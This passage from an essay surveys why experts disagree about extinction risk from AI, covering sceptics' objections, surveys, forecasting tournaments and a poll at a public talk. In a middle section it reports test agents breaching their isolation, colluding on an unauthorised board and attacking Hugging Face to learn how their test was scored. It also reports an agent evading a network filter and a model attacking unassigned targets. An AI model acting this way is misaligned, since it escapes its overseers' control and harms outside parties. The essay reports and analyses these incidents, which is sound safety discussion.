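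Many researchers dropped or qualified their objections during the interviews. Thirty people said at some point that general AI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates asked 58 people whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said yes. Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees. Of the 82 who replied, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it.

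These figures probably overstate how persuasive the arguments were. Gates was making a case as well as recording answers, and tended not to ask people who seemed annoyed whether they had changed their minds. The follow-up email didn't ask in which direction beliefs had moved, and people who had never accepted the first argument were more likely to report a lasting effect. One person categorized most of the answers, knowing who had given them. But only 41% of participants had heard of "AI alignment", so for many of them, dismissing the risk was a first reaction to an unfamiliar argument rather than a considered judgment.

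Those interviews took place before ChatGPT, and far more researchers must know the arguments now, but they still disagree. When the news site The Conversation more recently asked five experts the question in *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, three said no.

### General AI is far off, or language models will not lead to it

Among Gates's participants who thought general AI would never arrive, the usual reason was that they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. Yann LeCun develops this view further. Language models learn by predicting text, and LeCun thinks text captures too little about the physical world to teach a machine how that world behaves or how to plan in it. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him as saying that such models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models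 fail on problems that differ too much from their training data. The newspaper Expansión reported the same month that he rejected the claim that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship, was general AI.

Some recent evidence supports them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Doing the steps of research competently is evidently easier for agents than reaching a conclusion an expert would accept.

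The evidence on the other side is that AI models have improved quickly on tests of unfamiliar problems. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that people can solve without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored about 0.5%. By September, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under comparable conditions. The foundation does not claim that this makes Astra a general AI, and a sceptic can fairly say that developers are good at raising scores on whatever people measure. But anyone who cited this test in March as something language models couldn't do would have needed a different example by September.

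Even if LeCun is right about language models, he thinks human-level machines are possible and is trying to build them by another method. His objection is therefore about when and how they will arrive, and they could still be dangerous if they arrived in 2060 by a different method. For this reason, Nielsen leaves timing and method aside and begins his argument at the point where superintelligence already exists. Kruel's interviewees who dismissed the risk also can't all have done so mainly because they thought human-level AI was far off. Among the twenty who gave full forecasts, the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2035, yet most respondents in the series found extinction implausible.

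The distance to general AI does matter for deciding what to do now. If the systems that could endanger us will work on principles nobody has discovered, much of today's technical safety research may be wasted, just as a nineteenth-century engineer could not have done much for the safety of nuclear reactors. This is a respectable reason to put off the subject, but a weaker one for putting off work that doesn't depend on the machine's design, such as deciding who may inspect a laboratory or halt a dangerous project. The argument also assumes that a machine must be as general as a human before it is dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, denies this in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He thinks a system could be catastrophic without surpassing humans at everything, if it could manipulate people or pay them to do what it could not.

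### Intelligence brings no drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador stated this objection clearly in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an essay in Scientific American. They argue that animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because evolution favoured the ones that did. Intelligence is separate from these drives and helps an animal get what it already wants. The people who seek power are not reliably the cleverest. Machines did not evolve this way, so in their view there is no reason to expect machines to want power unless someone builds that desire in.

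The objection is right about AI's ancestry, and it refutes the film version of the risk, in which machines become conscious and resentful. But instrumental convergence does not depend on such a drive. In a talk on the interviews, Gates (2022) compared the danger to the way people step on ants that are in their way, without hating them.

A better sceptical objection is Thorstad's point that an agent may see that power would be useful and still not go after it. LeCun similarly proposes building guardrails into systems' objectives from the start, so that harmful means are not among the options. Many of Gates's participants had the same thought when they said that nobody would design the objective that way. Guardrails could work, but people have to state them correctly and training has to instil them.

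Nielsen rejects the objection that nobody would build agents with goals of their own. He thinks people obviously will, because assistants, trading systems and military robots are worth more when they act independently, and the market doesn't reward safety as much. He also doubts that people will be reluctant to hand over power. The Soviet Union built a system, Dead Hand, to launch its nuclear missiles automatically if the leadership died. If a government would automate that decision, companies will presumably automate lower-stakes ones such as purchasing.

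Another reason for dismissing the risk is doubt about what intelligence can achieve. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, from 2019, the computer scientist Ernest Davis disagreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others about how far greater intelligence means greater power, and about how hard it is to design a system that people can turn off. History partly supports his view on power, since few of the most powerful people were the cleverest of their time. But that comparison covers only the small range of intelligence among humans, so it would be weak evidence about a system that thinks much faster than any person and can run a million copies of itself.

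If the objection from drives is sound, it rules out the danger from hostile machines, but not from indifferent machines or from obedient ones used by someone who wants to do harm.

### AI is a tool, and engineers will correct it as they go

Engineers have reason to trust this argument, because it describes how they made other technologies safe. Early versions fail, people find out why, and later versions fail less. Gates's participants relied on this argument when they said that testing would catch the problem. William Uther, one of Kruel's interviewees, said in *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 3* that the problems would be "less 'Terminator' and more 'Sorcerer's apprentice'". Machines that do the wrong thing are a familiar problem, and Uther worried less about them because they aren't trying to hurt anyone.

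Nielsen, who accepts the risk, calls a broad version of this argument the best sceptical response. Societies let people innovate and then deal with the problems that follow, as they did when they protected the ozone layer with the Montreal Protocol. For every invention like leaded petrol, there are thousands whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. He expects this approach to work well for AI in the short term, and people who worry about extinction to keep looking wrong as a result.

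He replies that trial and error needs time between a warning and a disaster, and progress sometimes comes in a jump that experts did not foresee. Admiral William Leahy, for example, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off. Gates adds that trial and error also depends on being able to withdraw a failed version. A capable AI with the wrong goal would have an incentive to prevent that, so engineers might get only one attempt.

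#### The attack on Hugging Face

Until recently both sides had to argue this from toy examples. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the real systems of the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the test had involved about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to be isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored.

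It is hard to keep calling such a system only a tool. Its makers set a task and built a boundary, and the agents treated the boundary as an obstacle to a good score, which required no wish to dominate anyone. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, though on a small scale, and it happened in a real company's network. It also counts against the hope of Gates's participants that other AI systems would provide a check, since hundreds of these agents cooperated.

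The attack does not show that AI could cause extinction. Human hackers often break into companies' computers, and nothing in METR's account suggests that the agents could have harmed people on a large scale or resisted a determined shutdown. The attack also doesn't show that the agents had a lasting goal. They were pursuing something that mattered only within the test, and they were attacking systems because OpenAI had set them a hacking exercise.

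Sceptics can also point out that people noticed, stopped the agents and learned from the episode, so the method worked. Later events make this less reassuring. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The same month, The Next Web reported on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, it attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked to. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Engineers are correcting their systems, but the corrections have come after each failure, and the more capable model behaved worse in this test.

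If engineers always caught misalignment in time, it would never last long enough to kill everyone, so this objection would do more than any other to remove the risk. The record so far shows only that they have caught small failures in time.

### Physical limits give people many chances to intervene

Soon after the 2023 statement on extinction, four researchers, including Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, set out a detailed case against making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, though not at DeepMind. The four researchers assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence will exist, and ask how it would kill us.

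They start from how species die out. A common intuition is that the cleverer species eliminates the less clever one, but the land plants of the late Devonian period probably helped to cause a mass extinction by changing the atmosphere, and many of their victims were surely more intelligent than a plant. When one species does destroy another, it competes for resources, hunts, or ruins the other's habitat. AI is in no position to do any of these:

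- It doesn't compete with us for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and networks. A superintelligence would understand this and protect us, much as we have reason to protect the plants that make our oxygen.
- It can't hunt us unless governments give it control of weapons of mass destruction, which would be mad even if the AI were stupid.
- Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people decide to build and how they power them.

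To do without humans, AI would need automated mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. Robotics advances much more slowly than software, so this would take a long time, and at each stage people could see the danger growing and stop.

The comparison with oxygen is the weakest part of the argument. We protect plants because we can't replace them, but Richards and colleagues concede that a superintelligence with a fully automated economy might decide humans were superfluous. Companies are working hard to make machines need us less, and a system that understood its dependence on us might behave well until that dependence ended. So the argument, if it is right, postpones the danger to the end of a long process.

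It also assumes that killing people takes about as much machinery as replacing them, but Nielsen's example, a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola, would need only a laboratory and some willing or deceived humans. An AI that still depended on power stations would be foolish to release the virus, but a foolish AI, or one with badly chosen goals, might release it anyway. So might a human with apocalyptic beliefs. Nielsen notes that in 1995 police found that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had enough sarin to kill over four million people. Its members had many of the right materials but not quite enough competence, which AI could supply.

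Richards and colleagues anticipate the objection that an AI might manipulate people into doing its physical work. They answer that we should tackle the manipulation that already exists, as we do when we train people to recognise phishing. This advice is sensible, but phishing still deceives people despite that training.

Checkpoints are the best part of the argument, but they are only useful if developers are willing to stop at them while their rivals continue. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to its own considerable disadvantage, because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. In February, however, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it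 had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Nobody has a basis for these probabilities

Pei Wang told Kruel that it made little sense to talk about "probability" here unless one dropped the word's mathematical meaning. Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, have since turned this into a political criticism. Their 2025 position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, contrasts the frequency with which a coin lands heads with the guesses that surveys collect from AI researchers. No one has observed how often civilisations survive building superintelligence, so putting a percentage on the risk makes a guess look like a measurement, and officials find numbers persuasive.

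They also suspect that probability estimates are biased towards dangers with a short, simple story. Human rights violations could erode democracy, and a weakened democracy could then fail to cooperate against a later threat to human survival. This more complicated route to collapse seems to them about as plausible as misalignment, but hardly anyone estimates its probability. They admit that it would take empirical research to show such a bias.

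The criticism of the estimates' precision is correct. Grace and colleagues' own evidence of how far estimates shift with the wording of a question supports it more strongly than anything Müller and Spielkamp cite. Bengio suggests asking people about a sequence of better-defined events instead of the final catastrophe. This shows where two people disagree, but the overall estimate still depends on how the question is divided into events.

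But the objection applies equally to low estimates. If nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify Nilsson's 0.01% or Hayes's zero, and not knowing a probability is a poor reason to act as if it were zero. Governments and insurers also have to make decisions about events with no track record, and a personal estimate is often all they have. One standard version of decision theory allows this, since it takes an agent's own degrees of belief as the probabilities.

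Richards and colleagues support this point with Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other concern. Richards and colleagues ask whether researchers who really accepted this reasoning about AI would want to bomb the data centres. Most would say no, so at some level they must think extinction is very unlikely.

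This is a fair reply to anyone who relies on infinities. But a person can reject infinities and still be worried, because eight billion deaths is a finite number. At a 5% chance over the next century, the expected loss is 400 million lives, or four million a year. At Nilsson's 0.01% it is 8,000 a year, far below the roughly 1.2 million people who die on the world's roads. Someone who counts only people now alive has good reason to put road safety first if they believe Nilsson's number, but not if they believe the 5% figure. The choice depends on the probability, which nobody knows. Someone can also think the danger is serious and still think that bombing data centres would be wrong and wouldn't work.

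They also compare the risk to that of an asteroid impact, which the world spends relatively little to prevent because a large one is improbable. But researchers have nothing like the craters and telescope surveys that astronomers use to estimate that probability, and companies are paying to make AI more powerful.

Some people who accept the risk acknowledge weaknesses in the evidence. In AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1 to 10%. He thinks the case that AI will become very powerful is strong, but is less sure of the evidence for misalignment. AI Impacts warns readers to treat its interview series as evidence for the risk, not as an unbiased review. Nielsen compares the subject to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius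 and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about warming because each trusted a different simple model. Doubts about the evidence were reasonable in the 1900s, decades before better models arrived, but the planet was still going to warm.

### The subject is a distraction, and a convenient one for AI companies

Richards and colleagues consider attention the most important scarce resource. Legislators pass a limited number of laws each year, and researchers can study only so many problems. Richards and colleagues argue that work on surveillance, manipulation or biased software also makes a distant catastrophe less likely, whereas work on the catastrophe can make present harms worse. For example, a rule against publishing the inner workings of AI models might keep a dangerous system from spreading, but it would also protect monopolies and make the models harder to inspect. They want research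 on extinction to continue, but at a lower priority than problems that are already harming people.

Müller and Spielkamp add that talking about extinction suits the companies because it makes them look responsible without costing them anything soon. If superintelligence stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it wipes out humanity, lost profits won't matter. Rules on discrimination or energy use, by contrast, would cost them money now. In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with freely available models.

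Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction crowds out other concerns, using survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. The experiments don't show whether such talk diverts research grants or parliamentary time, which are limited. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey showed that extinction does not dominate researchers' concerns.

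The critics have a better argument about money. Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. It also paid for a fellow in the office of a senator who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI. These are signs of influence, which a democracy should care about. But a well-funded claim can still be true, and AI companies also spend money persuading people that AI is wonderful.

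The suspicion about regulation has some recent support. In September 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, which a large company can afford to follow more easily than a small one. Ng's theory predicts this, but one would also expect it from a company whose agents had attacked another firm two months earlier and which now wanted its competitors bound by the same rules. The theory doesn't explain as well why an academic with nothing to sell would be worried, or why OpenAI's next model was shelved.

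Nielsen accepts much of the critics' account of corporate influence, but he thinks companies have made extinction more likely by shaping the discussion of it to suit themselves. He thinks they encourage the belief that alignment matters most, because alignment research makes their products more pleasant and easier to sell. The technique that made ChatGPT polite came out of safety research, and ChatGPT's success helped start the current AI race.

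The charge of distraction is therefore about priorities and the charge of self-interest is about motives, so either could be correct without lowering the chance of catastrophe. Müller and Spielkamp more or less accept this, since they take long-term risks seriously and object mainly to treating superintelligence as inevitable. They want citizens to decide which AI systems get built and under what constraints. Many of the people most afraid of extinction also want citizens to decide, and would use that power to stop general AI from being built.

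## Studies of why experts disagree

Many researchers who accept the risk know the sceptics' reasons and find them unconvincing, so those reasons alone do not explain the split. It may arise because the sceptics have never heard a good case for the risk, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how the world changes, or because people believe what suits their careers. Researchers have tested some of these explanations with a survey, a forecasting tournament, a two-month debate and a poll at a public talk.

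### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Severin Field wanted to know whether sceptics had rejected the arguments or never come across them. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* he emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) replied. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, and he added about 100 doctoral students and 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He found most of his safety researchers through a Cambridge fellowship programme in AI safety, which also paid for the study.

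Participants rated how well they knew eight technical terms, four from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. They also rated their agreement with nine statements that Field had adapted from objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews. General AI here meant a system better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

The answers formed two loose clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and we can always turn a bad system off. People who expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls these the "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent" views. He counted two beliefs as linked even if their correlation was as low as 0.25, so the views are tendencies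 rather than distinct camps.

About 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (77% in the body of the paper), but 43% agreed that these risks are generally overstated. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least about a fifth of the participants must have agreed with both statements. Someone could consistently hold both views if they think the public debate exaggerates a real danger.

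Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. Field's abstract gives this as the share who "had heard of" it, which understates how familiar the term was. In his detailed results, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, so 37% knew at least a little about it. Some respondents evidently knew the idea but not the term, since 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in advanced AI, which is close to what the term means.

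The least concerned participants were the least familiar with the safety terms. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from not knowing the research rather than disagreeing with it.

Learning the concepts may make people concerned, but the correlation doesn't show that it does. People who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. A third factor, such as taking a job in AI safety, could also lead people both to learn the concepts and to worry.

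The relationship is also weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. A few safety researchers could account for much of this relationship. Their average scores in Field's table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had seven members. If all seven knew "scalable oversight" and none thought that we can always turn AI off, removing them would raise the 15% to above 20%. The remaining gap would depend on the answers of fewer than twenty people.

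Field also ran an experiment, which is better evidence about causes. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the software engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article on AI that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. Concern rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance, and no reading clearly raised it more than the others.

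Field did not find that the warnings moved readers more than the WIRED article did, which suggests that sceptics need more than to hear the case. But participants read for only five minutes, and the 87 people who got that far would have made groups of about 22, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. Some readers also understood the argument well and still rejected it. One complained that extending Moore's law in the same way would eventually give transistors smaller than the Planck length, which is far smaller than an atom.

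### When the two sides have to listen to each other

A stronger test is to have people explain their views to their opponents for weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2022 with a tournament on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The tournament had 169 participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. About half were specialists in these subjects. The others were mostly superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events a year or two ahead.

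*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants forecast alone, then joined a group made up of either superforecasters or specialists. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of specialists, and everyone forecast again after more debate. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process. The teams competed for money, as Astral Codex Ten's *the extinction tournament* explains, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy. Rewarding accuracy is difficult for forecasts of human extinction because no one would be alive to be paid if extinction occurred.

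The median AI specialist's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%. Specialists were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear and biological risks, but the gap was widest on AI.

Some readers suspected that the superforecasters hadn't absorbed the arguments, or that the specialists weren't the right people to make them. The institute therefore held a smaller, more intensive debate in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose eleven sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had argued well. Nine of the eleven were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended eleven concerned participants, who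 were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew AI well.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk and could question experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. Sceptics and concerned participants also met in pairs by video, and each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe more narrowly than this report does. They counted only human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. A future in which billions of people live under the permanent control of AI systems would not count.

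At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Two months later the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4 came out.

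These results are strong evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation, at least for people like the participants. The sceptics had spent 80 hours on the subject, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could describe the other's arguments well. But the study recruited people who disagreed strongly, so the debate can't show how an ordinary AI researcher would respond to the same process.

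Opponents also often fail to agree when they work together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had done joint research with proponents of rival theories. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% found the question too complicated to answer simply. The dispute over AI risk may be no more resistant to argument than other disputes among experts.

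#### What they disagreed about

They agreed that powerful AI is probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant an 88% chance, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Like many of Kruel's interviewees, the sceptics expected such AI to exist and most people to survive it.

The skeptical participants thought it would take a long time to automate the last few per cent of tasks, develop the robotics, and get businesses and governments to adopt the technology. They also thought that killing everyone would serve few of the goals a system might have, while the concerned participants feared that a system would cause extinction as a side effect of pursuing other goals.

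The two sides came surprisingly close when the organisers asked about a longer period and a wider set of disasters. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in human well-being to very low levels, in each case because of AI. The medians were:

| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
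| Between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median.)

So the sceptics expected nearly as much trouble as the concerned participants, but later. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. But the list mixes extinction with disasters that people could recover from, and the two groups still disagreed sharply about extinction. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally wipe out humanity by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.02%.

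Many of the sceptics didn't think they were dismissing the risk. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another participant thought the right policy would be the same whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%.

The organisers also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's estimates. They and the participants came up with about 250 candidates. The one that would most reduce the disagreement was whether METR, or a similar group, would find that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. The median sceptic gave such a finding a 1% chance, but would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, and would lower their estimate of the risk from 25% to about 23% if it didn't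 happen.

Even the answer to this question would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, so two reasonable people could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree almost as much as they do now.

The sceptics were also interested in whether a developer would try to disable one of its own expensive AI systems because it had sought power. The organisers' examples of seeking power included a system hacking on its own initiative. The attack on Hugging Face comes close to this, although it grew out of a hacking exercise. Asking the same eleven sceptics again would be more useful than most new surveys, because they had said in advance that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory.

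The two sides would also defer to different people. The organisers asked participants how their own estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five named safety researchers, including Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, halved theirs. The median estimate among concerned participants would fall from 25% to 6%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether other superforecasters would become more worried.

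Trusting people whose judgment has seemed good before is reasonable, but eleven concerned forecasters who all rely on the same few safety researchers do not provide eleven independent opinions. The same is true of the superforecasters.

The two groups' forecasts reflected different ideas of what is normal. The sceptics started from the observations that the world usually changes slowly and that humans have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics applied this to the claim that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned participants applied it to the claim that humans would go on surviving beside something much cleverer. The answer to a forecasting question about 2030 can't show which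 starting point is right.

#### Who has been right so far

Some questions in the 2022 tournament now have answers. On three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, AI did better than both the specialists and the superforecasters expected. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI won a gold medal at the Olympiad in July 2025, and the specialists had put the chance of that happening by then at 8.6% and the superforecasters at 2.3%.

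This is a small point in the specialists' favour. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate, and participants who had predicted the short term well were as worried about the long term as the others. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the specialists more so. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps specialists expect technology in general to move fast, and that happened to be right for AI.

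### How a moderate disagreement multiplies

A gap between 0.1% and 25% looks as if one side must have lost its senses. Arithmetic offers a less insulting explanation. Several sceptics in the debate objected above all that extinction requires a long chain of events, each of which might not happen. Suppose there are five necessary steps. Someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, gets:

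0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

Someone who gives each step 30% gets:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24%

The first answer is about seventy times the second, although neither person gave an extreme estimate for any single step. If two people's estimates differ by a factor of r at each of n steps, their final answers differ by a factor of rⁿ. With seven steps instead of five, these two people's answers would differ by a factor of almost 400.

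The calculation also works backwards. If the two groups had reached their opening medians of 25% and 0.1% by multiplying the probabilities of five equally likely steps, the concerned would have given each step about 76% and the sceptics about 25%. But they agreed that powerful AI was about 90% likely. If that was one of the five steps, they disagreed only on the other four, at about 73% each for the concerned and 18% for the sceptics. That is still an ordinary disagreement, as large as some people have about elections.

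This is an illustration, since few of the participants are likely to have reached their numbers by multiplying. It also doesn't show who is right. Sceptics who multiply can easily get too low a number if they forget that each probability has to assume the earlier steps have already happened. For example, the chance that AI systems escape human control may be small in general but much larger if they are superhuman and have bad goals. There may also be several routes to catastrophe, so a step that looks necessary may be avoidable. And a worried person can multiply the probabilities of everything that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a low chance of survival.

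Someone who can't decide between the two outlooks could average them in two ways. Taking the midpoint at each of the five steps makes each step 50% likely, for a total risk of about 3%. Treating the outlooks as equally likely to be right and averaging their final estimates gives about 8.5%. The second method is better if the same underlying fact, such as how hard AI systems are to control, makes every step likely or every step unlikely.

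### An evening's persuasion at Harvard

The audience at the Harvard talk in March 2026 changed their views in about an hour, whereas the debaters had hardly changed theirs in two months. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier designs could. Audience members asked questions at the end.

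Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered Kestin and Soares's questions both before and after. Of those 89, 54 did not change their estimate of the risk, and the mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the shift look bigger than it was.

Newcomers to the arguments changed their estimates the most. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 32 who knew a great deal, seven raised their estimates and one lowered theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, which is slightly worrying given that they had listened to one advocate for an evening.

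Familiarity had no clear relationship with concern before the talk, contrary to the pattern in Field's survey. This is probably because people who know little about AI risk and aren't worried about it usually don't attend a talk arguing that everyone will die, so the newcomers who came were already as worried as the experts. Selection effects can make a correlation disappear in this way, and can also help create one, as when a survey recruits safety researchers from a fellowship.

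The audience had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Although the poll was anonymous, some people may have given the answer they thought was expected. Forty people answered only the first poll, and some of them may have left because they were unimpressed. Soares also both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Still, if the shift was real, it fits with the debate in suggesting that a good presentation can sway people who haven't yet formed a view, but does much less to people who have. Unfamiliarity therefore plausibly helps explain the views of the many researchers who have given the subject little thought, but not those of committed sceptics.

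### The habits of a profession

David Krueger thinks researchers' unfamiliarity has historical causes. He explained why in an April 2023 New Scientist article, titled *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* online and *Facing AI extinction* in the magazine. When he came into AI, he already knew the argument that AI systems might seek power and resist being switched off, and he assumed researchers had good reasons not to worry about it. After ten years in the field, he had concluded that the main reasons were "cultural and historical".

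According to Krueger, AI researchers had promised human-level machines several times and failed to deliver them. By 2012 most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. When people outside the field began to worry about extinction, researchers assumed they were ignorant and had read too much science fiction. But Krueger found that the researchers often didn't know the arguments they were dismissing. He adds that no safe experiment can establish whether a system would kill everyone, which makes the worry easy to dismiss in a field that relies on experiments.

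This fits much of what Kruel and Gates heard from researchers. It also explains how intelligent people could dismiss an argument without refuting it, since they may see no need to refute an idea their profession treats as silly. But this is Krueger's impression as one insider, and he was arguing for the risk when he gave it. He doesn't offer a way to tell whether researchers dismiss the risk out of habit or after judging the argument. Those who have lived through several rounds of failed promises about human-level AI are also partly right to be slow to believe the next one.

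The account also applies best to the period he was describing. Since 2023 the leading companies have openly pursued general AI, and it is no longer eccentric for a young researcher to ask what happens if they succeed. If scepticism came mainly from old habits, it should fade as people who started after ChatGPT replace those who remember the earlier disappointments. A survey comparing researchers by the year they entered the field could test this.

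Communities that accept the risk also have habits. A newcomer to an AI safety group learns which writers to admire and which objections sound naive, and may pick up a high p(doom) much as an earlier generation picked up a low one.

### Careers, sales and the charge of marketing

Each side also accuses the other of having financial motives. One accusation is that researchers and companies dismiss the risk because they would lose work, funding or customers if they took it seriously. The other is that AI companies spread alarm, partly to shape regulation, as Ng suspects, and partly because the danger makes their products sound powerful.

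The charges lead to different predictions about executives. Those with the most AI to sell should encourage fear of extinction if it helps sell AI, but play it down if it puts off customers and invites regulation.

At the companies that exist mainly to build general AI, the heads have all acknowledged that it could cause extinction. That is true of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of Elon Musk at xAI. At most of the largest technology companies, executives have said something quite different:

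- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about general AI arriving, or arriving fast.
- Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, now Meta, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and answered "more hysterical".
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was no different from how microwaves work.

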